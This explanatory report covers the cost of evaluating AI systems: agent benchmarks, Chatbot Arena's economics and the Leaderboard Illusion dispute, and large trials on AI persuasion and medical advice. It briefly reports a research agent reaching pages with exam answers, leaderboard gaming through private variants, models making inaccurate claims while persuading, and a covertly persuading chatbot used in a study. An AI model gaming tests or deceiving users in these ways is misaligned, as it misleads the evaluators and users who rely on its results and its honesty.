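With five such tasks p is 6.3%, and with six it is 3.1%, so an agent needs at least six to pass the usual 5% threshold. On the 48 SWE-bench tasks common to all the agents, six tasks equal a gap of 12.5 percentage points. In practice each agent usually solves some tasks that the other doesn't, and the researchers estimate that 80% power requires a true gap of about 21 points.

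The most accurate SWE-bench run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks, a gap of 14.6 percentage points that wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A company choosing between them can't tell from these results whether the more expensive agent is worth five times the price, nor can it conclude that the two are equally good. For each of seven benchmarks, Srinivasan and Menzies also ranked the agents by cost, keeping only those whose accuracy no cheaper agent had matched. In 27 of the 35 steps from one agent to the next, more expensive one, the gain in accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

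The project has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, according to a notice on its website. The notice doesn't mention money, so cost may not be the reason. The total on the website is now 26,597 episodes, but the top three agents on every benchmark still run on models from 2025.

### Making static benchmarks cheaper

Evaluation was already expensive before agents. In 2022, Stanford researchers released HELM, a large collection of mostly static tests, and ran 30 models through 42 scenarios, such as answering questions or summarizing text. Hugging Face puts the total cost at roughly $100,000, more than twice HAL's. Testing a model through a company's interface cost between $85 and $10,926, and testing an open model took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours.

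Most of that computation wasn't needed to rank the models. Hugging Face cites an analysis by Perlitz and colleagues, who cut it by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same order. This works because static benchmarks often have far more questions than a ranking requires. If a model gets 60% of 14,000 questions right, the standard error of its score is 0.4 points. A random sample of 1,000 questions takes a fourteenth of the computation and raises the standard error to 1.5 points, which is still low enough to separate models 10 points apart.

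Researchers can do better than a random sample by choosing informative questions. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates both how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

and the answer carries p(1 − p) units of information about θ. That quantity is largest, 0.25, when the model has an even chance. At a 95% chance it is 0.0475, so five very easy questions reveal slightly less than one well-matched question. Researchers first fit these difficulties to the answers of many earlier models, then give a new model only a small, well-chosen set. A method called tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions, to 100 with an error of about 2%. A random 100 would typically miss by 4 or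 5 points.

A third approach is to test in stages. Flash-HELM gives every model a short, cheap test, then runs detailed tests only on the models that rank near the top. This leaves the exact order of the lower-ranked models less certain, but few people need to know it.

### Why agents save less

Ndzomga tried a similar selection on agents, keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a benchmark about 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if every task costs the same. Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5 times. Even in the hardest check, where the new agents used scaffolds that hadn't been used to choose the tasks, the best selection methods ranked about 90% of pairs of agents in the same order as the full benchmark.

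The filter can cut the cost by a little more than it cuts the number of tasks, because it drops the hard tasks on which agents spend the most. Going by the costs that Srinivasan and Menzies report, the 27 middling tasks account for only 44% of the bill for the 48 SWE-bench tasks. Running only those 27 therefore cuts the cost by a factor of 2.3, while the number of tasks falls by a factor of 1.8. The shorter test also understates what the agent would cost in use, by about 20% on SWE-bench.

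Even so, this is far less than a factor of 100. Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to remove, usually dozens or a few hundred, and each remaining task still needs a long episode. Their tasks are also poor substitutes for one another. On Online Mind2Web, for example, the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks was 0.03, so success on one task barely predicts success on another.

Static questions usually reach every model in much the same form, but a new scaffold can make some tasks easier and others harder, so the difficulties estimated from older agents no longer apply. When Ndzomga tested agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, the reduced benchmarks explained at most 65% of the variation in full scores, compared with 90% for agents similar to earlier ones. The predicted rankings remained much more accurate than the predicted scores. But an evaluator checking whether an agent can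 do a dangerous task at all needs the score, not the rank, and the filter may have removed that task because no earlier agent could do it. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark after a large jump in capability.

The full ranking is itself uncertain, so there is also less to preserve than the 90% figure suggests. A ranking from single runs on 50 tasks partly reflects chance variation, and a smaller benchmark that reproduces the ranking also reproduces some of that variation.

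Srinivasan and Menzies saved more by tackling an easier problem, choosing which agent to use. Their best method, successive halving, gives every agent a similar small budget to run some tasks, drops the lower-scoring half and divides more money among the rest, repeating until few are left. Testing all 34 SWE-bench agents on all 48 tasks would cost $5,400. Successive halving picked an acceptable agent 80% of the time for $354, about one-fifteenth as much.

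An acceptable agent is one within the buyer's price limit whose accuracy isn't significantly below that of the best affordable agent. This standard is lenient on a benchmark where a 14.6-point difference isn't significant. With a quarter of the full budget, the method found the best agent 60.5% of the time, and its choices were on average only 1.4 points worse than the best. The researchers also let it see each episode's cost before paying, which a real evaluator can't do, and its advantage was smaller without that information.

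PaperBench costs much more than anything HAL ran in full, and leaves even less room for savings. An agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a second model grades the work against 8,316 criteria. With OpenAI's o1 as the agent, model calls cost about $400 a paper and grading $66. Hugging Face estimates that one complete run costs about $9,500, or $475 an episode. The money for one episode would pay for about 178 ten-minute conversations with people. Running six models three times each, a modest design for a published comparison, would cost $171,000.

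OpenAI offers a cheaper version for groups that can't afford this. The agent writes the code but nobody runs it, which cuts the bill to about $4,200. This version therefore doesn't check whether the code produces the paper's results.

### Does the cost keep outsiders from checking?

The EvalEval Coalition argues that costs like these have made evaluation a barrier to accountability. In its view, academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they run into technical problems. Hugging Face's article concludes that "whoever can pay for the evaluation gets to write the leaderboard." If only the largest AI companies can afford reliable tests, the public has to depend on the companies' own results.

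The prices support part of this, and so do a few cases of evaluators cutting back. HAL skipped the $20,000 run, and *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested only three commercial research agents because testing them is expensive and slow. One of the three, Gemini Deep Research, had visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions. A company might not look for such a flaw in its own product, so the agents left out of the study may matter. The claim about government institutes is weaker, since the same article notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has run experiments with millions of agent steps.

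An obvious reply is that AI keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If agent tasks follow the same trend, an evaluator with a fixed budget would have to wait

years = ln(cost today / budget) / ln 13

Bringing the $320,000 version of HAL down to $40,000 would take about ten months, and down to $10,000 about sixteen.

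But the 13-fold figure applies to a level of ability, not to a particular model. After ten months, the evaluator could cheaply test a new model as capable as last year's best, but testing last year's best model would cost the same as before unless its maker had cut the price. Someone who wants to know whether the latest model is safe can't substitute a cheaper one.

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, explains how evaluations can become more expensive while AI abilities become cheaper. Reasoning models do better when they use more computation to think, so thorough and timely tests of the newest ones may cost millions of dollars a year. But the price of a given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, so many people will soon be able to afford whatever abilities the tests find. An evaluator who waits for the price to drop would learn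 about a dangerous ability at about the same time as everyone else.

Costs from 2026 fit this account. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines ten benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In June a full run cost $9,940 with Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 with the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, and Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. Even Humanity's Last Exam, a static set of very hard academic questions, cost about $2,200 with Fable 5, the most Artificial Analysis (2026) had paid to run that test with any model.

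The tests also become more demanding. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave agent tasks more weight in the index, raised the limit on one of them from 100 turns to 250, and dropped a test that no longer separated the best models. On the revised index, Fable 5 scored 60 points at an average cost of $3.25 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at 4 cents per task.

Cheaper models quickly caught up. By mid-July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of Fable 5 and cost $1.04 a task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison pointed to a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that scored 50 for about 3 cents a task, a tenth of the cost of models with similar scores. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which regained the top score. It cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75% (Artificial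 Analysis, 2026).

The coalition's argument is therefore strongest for the weeks after a release and for tests that need many repetitions. A university group with a grant can afford a single index run at $5,000 to $10,000, but eight runs with Fable 5 would have cost about $80,000, and the model's successor came out less than three months after it.

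## Chatbot Arena: unpaid volunteers and donated model access

By June 2026, visitors to the website Arena had cast more than 82 million votes on which of two AI models gave the better answer, according to Angelopoulos's *$100M in eight months*. Arena did not pay the voters but let them use the models for free. At 80 cents each, the price of a human judgement in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, the votes would have cost about $66 million.

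Students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, in spring 2023. They had trained their own chatbot, Vicuna, and had no good way to show whether it was better than its rivals. Wei-Lin Chiang, one of the founders, explained in Latent Space's *In the Arena* that a request for an email or a story has no correct answer to check against. People also find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score a single answer.

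### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types any prompt, and the site chooses two models and shows their answers, labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

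A plain win rate would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model a strength. If the strengths of A and B are a and b, then

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

This is the same curve as in item response theory, with a second model in place of the exam question. Chatbot Arena calculates the published score by multiplying each model's strength by about 174, to match the scale of chess ratings, and adding a constant.

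Suppose A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B, with no ties. The odds are 640/360, or 1.78, and their natural logarithm is 0.575, so A's score is 100 points higher. If B beats a third model, C, equally often, A should be 200 points ahead of C and win 76% of their votes, even if voters have never compared the two. With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs, so the site saves a lot of votes by not having to test each pair thoroughly.

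Chatbot Arena still needs many votes because the best models have similar scores. A model with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4% of the time, and detecting that lead with 80% power would take about 9,500 votes between the two models. At 80 cents each, the comparison would cost $7,600. Favoring the most informative pairs reduces the number of votes only slightly. In a simulation, Chiang and colleagues needed 16,400 votes to reach a given precision on the scores this way, and 17,200 when they picked pairs at random.

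### What a free vote costs

Someone has to pay to generate the models' answers. In the data up to January 2024, the average prompt had 95 tokens, the average answer had 269, and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns. Two models answer each prompt, so a vote uses about 250 input tokens and 700 output tokens. At the September 2026 prices given earlier, that would cost 3.7 cents with GPT-6 Astra and less than a twentieth of a cent with GPT-6 Luna. Current models probably cost more than this, since many of them reason at length before answering.

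Most conversations on Arena don't end in a vote. The site has had more than 700 million conversations, or between eight and nine per vote. Many visitors come only to chat with a model of their choice. The founders told Latent Space that they decided against limiting free use to people who vote, because they wanted as many visitors as possible and expected some of them to start voting. If every conversation cost 3.7 cents, a vote would cost about 32 cents, still less than half the price of a paid judgement.

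Sponsors covered these costs at first. Chiang and colleagues thank the data-science site Kaggle, the venture capital firm a16z, Google, Microsoft and several companies that host AI models, but don't give amounts or distinguish money from donated computing and model access. Developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked with the researchers to add new models. According to the notes to a podcast episode, *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, a partner at a16z later set up a legal entity for the project and gave it grants before the researchers had agreed to start a company.

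Chatbot Arena became a company in April 2025. McKay, in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, reports that its legal name is Arena Intelligence Inc. and that it had a million monthly visitors at the time. LMArena dropped the "LM" from its name in January 2026. The amounts below come from LMArena's announcement of its January funding, The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

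| Date | Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | sponsors and grants | not published |
| May 2025 | investors | $100 million |
| December 2025 | customers | $30 million a year |
| January 2026 | investors | $150 million, valuing the company at $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | customers | $100 million a year |
| October 2026 | investors | $200 million, valuing the company at $3.1 billion |

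Since September 2025, AI developers and other businesses have been able to buy detailed analyses of how Arena's users rate their models. They pay by volume, so the yearly sales figures project the current pace over a full year and could fall quickly. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares the business to Nielsen, which measures television audiences.

Angelopoulos said the first $100 million would mainly pay for model calls for free users. At 80 cents each, the same sum would buy 125 million judgements, more than all the votes Arena has collected. The comparison is rough because the money also pays for staff and new software, and the company hasn't published what it has spent. Still, unpaid voting at this scale is cheap only if someone is willing to finance a free chatbot for millions of people.

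### What the low price determines

Arena doesn't recruit its voters, so they are self-selected. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and by late 2025 a quarter of Arena's users worked in software. Angelopoulos accepts this limit: "We represent the people that come and vote." More votes reduce the random error in a ranking but can't make up for people who never visit.

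The voters also write their own prompts. This keeps the test fresh and varied, and in early 2024 the largest of 600 topics made up only 1% of the prompts. However, many everyday requests reveal little difference between models. When Chiang and colleagues had a model judge 30 prompts per topic, GPT-4 beat the weaker Llama-2-70b on 97% of requests to program a game in Python but only 53% of requests for film recommendations. A paid test could leave out the film requests, but volunteers will still make them because they choose what to ask.

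Chatbot Arena conversations average 1.3 turns, so most votes follow a single exchange. The air-purifier return in Zhou and colleagues' study took eight turns. A single exchange would rarely show that a model loses track of long conversations.

A volunteer's vote records which answer they preferred, which may not be the more accurate one. To measure the difference, Chiang and colleagues asked two graduate students to fact-check 160 pairs of answers from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B, which took three to five minutes per pair. The volunteers had preferred GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the time, and the students preferred it 87% and 89% of the time. On Arena's scale, GPT-4 Turbo's lead was about 250 points among the volunteers and 330 to 370 among the students. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to factual errors that volunteers overlooked, so the ranking probably understates the lead of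 a model whose main advantage is accuracy.

Arena can correct for some other voter habits. People tend to prefer longer answers, for example, so its statisticians add the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry calculation and estimate how the models would compare at equal length. They do the same for headings and bullet points. They can't correct for errors that voters didn't notice this way, because the votes contain no information about them. Agent Mode, which Arena launched in about May 2026, addresses the problem more directly. According to Angelopoulos, it measures whether a model completes long tasks and how often the model makes things up.

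### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The most detailed criticism concerns the companies being ranked. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought the site was showing their model too rarely.

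"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model under code names and published only the score of the version they released. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in the weeks before it released Llama 4 and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025, while no university group had any.

Picking the best of several scores exaggerates the winner's strength, because the highest score usually owes something to luck. If N versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of σ, the best one will on average be too high by

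σ × c(N)

where c(N) is about 0.6 for two versions, 1.5 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. With 3,000 votes per version σ is about 6 points, so the best of 27 identical versions would look roughly 13 points too strong.

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

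LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. They did, but this doesn't answer the criticism, since a company that may publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from this kind of overlap. LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but this comes from a simulation in which they chose how much the versions differed. Elsewhere they give about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena's own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to what the formula gives for luck alone. LMArena adds that the error disappears as new votes come in after the release.

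New votes remove the luck, but part of the gain can remain. If voters really like some of the 27 versions more than others, the company keeps a version that suits Arena's voters. LMArena regards this as a proper use of a benchmark, because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues regard it as fitting a model to one unusual audience. Both can be correct, and which matters more depends on whether the model also improves for people who don't vote. The Llama 4 case suggests that it may not always. Meta had entered a version customized to appeal to human voters. The organizers wrote, in a statement that Willison quotes, that Meta should have made this clearer, and they then changed their rules.

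Developers that serve their own models receive every prompt the site sends them, which shows them what its users ask. In their second finding, Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models had a share of 40.9%, but the two sides are counting different sets of models. Singh and colleagues list another 29.7% separately, for models that anyone can download but whose training data or code isn't public. Adding the two groups gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

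This data could be valuable because prompts recur. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word the following month. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena conversations won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts. The copy whose mixture was 70% Arena conversations won 49.9%, though its score on the MMLU exam was slightly lower. LMArena points out that a language model judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a model would gain with human voters. It does show that the training improved performance on prompts like Arena's but hardly anywhere else.

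### Is the funding to blame, or the rules?

Singh and colleagues blame rules that the organizers could change. They asked the organizers to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at once. They also asked them to retire open and commercial models at equal rates, list every retired model, and show models more often only when their scores are uncertain. None of this would cost much money. LMArena agreed to mark retired models. It kept unlimited private testing, subject to capacity, but said it would state openly that every developer may use it. If a company tests more than 10 versions at once, LMArena labels the score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

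LMArena says its policy on private tests dates from March 2024, a year and a half before it sold anything, which is also evidence against blaming the customers. Angelopoulos also says companies can't pay to be listed or removed.

But relying on volunteers creates some of the dependence on developers. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. Volunteers get only the models' answers in return for voting, so showing weak models equally often would give them less reason to take part. Unreleased models also attract voters, and only the developers can supply them. A developer that had to publish every private score might stop submitting unreleased models.

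Since September 2025, the companies most affected by a strict limit on private tests have also been potential customers of Arena, which is a further reason for caution. Arena could still adopt such a limit, and might even gain from it, since its analyses are worth little if nobody trusts the ranking. In February 2026 it started a program to fund independent academic research on evaluation. The program may produce better methods, but Arena still makes the decision about private tests.

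Chatbot Arena's rivals have found no obvious way around the problem. Yupp, which also asked the public to compare models, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million, according to The Next Web. Design Arena had about 5.3 million users in August 2026. Sacra reports that most of its revenue comes from businesses, including leading AI developers that pay for private evaluations and preference data.

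The alternative is to pay a panel of voters chosen to match the population. In early 2024 Arena had about 8,000 votes per model. Buying that many at 80 cents each would cost $6,400 per new model, and somewhat more if the panel members also had to hold the conversations. A foundation could cover the 20 most important releases of a year for about $128,000, without asking any developer for money. The panel would correct for who votes, but its members would be writing prompts because they were paid to, and they would overlook factual errors as easily as the volunteers do unless they were also paid for the time to check.

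## Online trials with thousands of participants: political persuasion and medical advice

Researchers can pay very large numbers of people to talk to a chatbot if almost any adult is a suitable participant. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models try to change people's minds about British politics. The experiments, run with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had 76,977 participants and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations.

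### How the persuasion experiments worked

Each participant first answered three questions about a political position, each on a scale from 0 to 100. One position was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing cost more. A model then argued for the position in a written chat of up to ten turns, and the participant answered the same questions again. A control group mostly chatted with a model about harmless subjects, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

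The researchers randomized several things at once, including the model, its persuasion strategy and whether it received information about the participant, so each conversation counted towards several comparisons. In the third experiment, they used about 16,000 conversations to compare three models, eight strategies and the effect of personal information. Separate studies would have needed far more people.

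The average effect was 9.4 points, and the most persuasive combinations reached 15.9. Some choices mattered much more than others:

| What the researchers changed | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| a conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.6 |
| a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| picking the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies (open models) | 2.3 |
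| telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| ten times as much computation in training the model | 1.6 |
| giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The researchers reused 56,283 paid conversations from the first experiment to train another model to pick the best reply. Choosing among replies made each new conversation more expensive, because the persuading model had to write 12 to 20 replies for every one it sent.

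The gains in persuasion often came with a loss of accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that has to produce many claims may run out of reliable ones. The false claims didn't seem to cause the gains in persuasion, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use real facts.

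Checking all 466,769 claims by hand would have cost about $373,000, even at 80 cents each, the price given earlier in this reference for a simple human judgement. The researchers used a model with web search instead, and paid two professional fact-checkers to review 198 messages. The model's accuracy scores correlated with theirs at 0.84.

### What the large sample was for

Participants cost an estimated £410,000, or about $540,000 at $1.33 to the pound. The researchers paid a fixed fee for taking part, and the estimate assumes it came to £12 an hour, which several of them paid in a later study. It also assumes that the questions added six minutes to the average nine-minute conversation. With a one-third platform fee, each conversation would cost £4, and there were about 102,000 conversations, including the control group's. Paying for the conversation time alone would cost £245,000, and paying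 the platform's minimum wage would roughly halve either figure.

Most of that money wasn't needed to show that AI can persuade people. For an outcome on a scale, the earlier sample-size formula becomes

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The published standard errors imply that σ is about 14 points after adjustment for people's starting opinions. The cost at £4 a conversation then depends very heavily on the question:

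| Difference to detect | Example | Conversations per group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | whether a good chatbot persuades at all | about 31 | about £250 |
| 3.5 points | old and new GPT-4o | about 250 | about £2,000 |
| 1.6 points | ten times the training computation | about 1,200 | about £9,600 |
| 0.43 points | personal information | about 16,600 | about £133,000 |

The last result was still worth paying for, because many people feared that AI would persuade voters by tailoring arguments to them. A small study that found no significant effect couldn't have ruled out a gain of 2 or 3 points from tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues put the gain between 0.2 and 0.6 points, which is strong evidence that this kind of tailoring adds little.

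The number of available people was also a constraint. Hackenburg and colleagues explain in the version published in *Science* that the 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people, because many took part in more than one experiment. *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments* (Denison, 2026), a case study published by Prolific, evidently describes the same experiments without naming the client. Prolific's staff recruited from the platform's UK waiting list, adjusted the study descriptions and sent reminders. Denison says the work took nine weeks, but the researchers' dates for the three experiments add up to 14 weeks, spread over five months.

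The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to which AISI belongs, funded the work. A Leverhulme Trust fellowship supported one of the lead researchers, and the team used Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer. A university group that copied the design would have to find its own computing resources as well as the money to pay participants.

### When the persuader is a person

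Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI persuades better than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with ordinary Prolific workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers. Each conversation with a human persuader now needed two people online at once, and some of the persuaders were expensive.

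The table shows estimates of what the researchers paid per conversation, based on the published hourly rates and median conversation lengths. The estimates include pay for both people, bonuses for individual conversations, and each group's paid preparation or coaching. They exclude platform fees, prizes and waiting time.

| Persuaders | Conversations | Persuader's hourly pay | Estimated pay per conversation | AI's lead |
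|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | 1,108 | £12 | £6 | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | 993 | £24 | £16 | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 1,030 | £30 | £31 | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 1,081 | £30 | £29 | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 975 | £140 | £35 | 5.9 points |

Debaters cost nearly as much per conversation as canvassers, despite a much lower wage. Paying them for eight hours of research each cost about £13,400, almost twice their wages for the conversations. The tournament was another large fixed cost. The researchers ran 9,475 conversations between 1,154 competitors and 2,634 people they tried to persuade to find the 87 winners. If everyone earned £12 an hour, the tournament cost about £53,000 before fees, more than three times the £16,000 for the winners' conversations in the main study.

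An AI persuader costs far less. Its replies averaged 294 words over about six turns, which would cost roughly 20 cents at the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, so nearly all the expense is the £2.80 for the person on the other side. When one AI group serves as the comparison for k human groups of equal size, the most economical ratio is

AI conversations / conversations per human group = √(k × Cₕ / Cₐ)

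where Cₕ and Cₐ are the costs of a human-led and an AI-led conversation. In the first two experiments there were four human groups, with an average cost of about £21, compared with £3 for AI. The formula gives a ratio of 5.3. The actual ratio was 6.2, although this may be partly accidental, since the software could assign someone to a human persuader only when one was free.

A shortage of participants also narrowed the study. Hackenburg and colleagues used ten political positions instead of 707 and six models instead of 19. When the aim was to change opinions, they gave the models only the fact-based strategy. They aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group and recruited as many participants as the Prolific pool, the timetable and the budget allowed. This is better evidence that cost limited a study than an inference from prices, though it doesn't show which of the three limits was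 reached first.

A thousand conversations were more than enough for the main question, since each of AI's leads in the table is at least five times its standard error. That number was too small to show whether coaching helped the debaters, whose effect rose by 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). Detecting a true gain of 1 point with 80% power would take about 4.6 times as many conversations both before and after coaching. That would add roughly £145,000 to the cost, and each debater would have to hold about 85 conversations before coaching and 115 after, instead of about 18 and 25.

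The researchers learned more from a cheaper change to the design, in which they limited AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before sending each one, as the debaters did. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver. The test required about 1,400 more conversations with ordinary people but no more experts.

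In a final experiment, the best-paid professionals, 18 canvassers from a fundraising company that had worked for Save the Children, asked participants to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers had good reason to pay for this test, because Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that effects on opinions and on behavior can be uncorrelated, so a survey question may be a poor substitute for a donation.

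All four experiments cost an estimated £290,000, including the tournament, prizes and platform fees, and produced about 28,000 conversations. The earlier study cost an estimated £245,000 and produced 102,000 conversations. Neither estimate includes the time spent on questions. For a similar amount of money, the researchers got a little more than a quarter as many conversations as in the earlier study. AISI funded this study too.

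### Eight weeks instead of 14 minutes

Both studies measured what happens when people are paid to discuss politics with a chatbot. Outside an experiment, people could close the window or change the subject. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group's chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no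 question about the policy.

The long design took a lot of participants' time and needed a custom-built chatbot that people would keep using. If each person spent 15 minutes a week on paid tasks for eight weeks, for example, that would be two hours. At £12 an hour plus the platform fee, this would cost £32 per person and about £100,000 in total. The actual cost could be far lower if the researchers paid only for the surveys and people used the chatbot because they found it useful.

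At such prices, three groups of about 1,050 people are a reasonable size, but too small to measure a very weak effect precisely. Without adjustment for starting opinions, groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.034 would take about 13,600 people per group, each taking part for eight weeks. Adjustment considerably reduces both the detectable difference and the required group size, because people's earlier opinions predict much of their later ones. The result is convincing evidence that the effect was small, but a less convincing estimate of its exact size.

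Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. Hackenburg and colleagues had raised the same doubt in 2025, although their participants chatted for seven turns on average when only two were required. The short studies are still informative about a campaign that can get people to talk, for instance by text message, but much less informative about a chatbot that people use mainly for other things.

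Researchers can also measure how long the effects last without paying for weeks of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote to their 2026 participants again in September and asked the same questions. Among the 2,782 who answered about their political opinions, most of them ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers hadn't planned this follow-up in advance, but it required only a short survey per person and greatly changed the practical meaning of the original result.

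### Medical advice: good models, poor results

Ordinary adults are also the right participants for testing medical chatbots, since they are the people who ask whether a headache is serious. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran such a trial with 1,298 people in the UK. They posted the paper, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, in 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026.

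Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a person's symptoms and circumstances. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what the person should do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
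|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People without an assigned model | 47.0% | about the same as with a model |

People who used the models named relevant conditions less often than people who looked for information in their own way, and were no better at deciding what to do. An evaluator who had tested only the models would have expected them to help people a great deal.

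Some of the failures occurred because people left out important details. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pain after a takeaway meal but not exactly where it hurt or how often, and the model suggested indigestion. At other times the model gave the right answer and the person didn't use it. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of its conversations, but its users included one in their final answers roughly half as often.

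The researchers also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted this. The models did well on exam questions about similar medical problems, but those scores predicted participants' results poorly. Simulated patients, played by language models, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, at least 26 percentage points more than real people using the same chatbots. This error is larger than the 14-point gap that Zhou and colleagues found with simulated customers, and it could lead a company to release a medical chatbot that doesn't help its users.

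The trial was big enough to support its main finding, a gap of 12.5 percentage points (34.5% versus 47.0%). With about 325 people in each group and one answer from each person, it could reliably detect a difference of about 11 points. It would probably have missed a 3-point difference between two of the models.

Paying 1,298 participants £12 an hour for half an hour each would cost about £10,400, including the usual platform fee. The half-hour and the wage are assumptions, but even doubling the time would raise the cost to only £21,000.

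### Are these studies beyond an academic budget?

The estimates, which all include a one-third platform fee for Prolific participants or their equivalent, range widely:

| Study | Scale | Estimated participant bill |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | about 102,000 conversations | £410,000 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | about 28,000 conversations, including the tournament | £290,000 |
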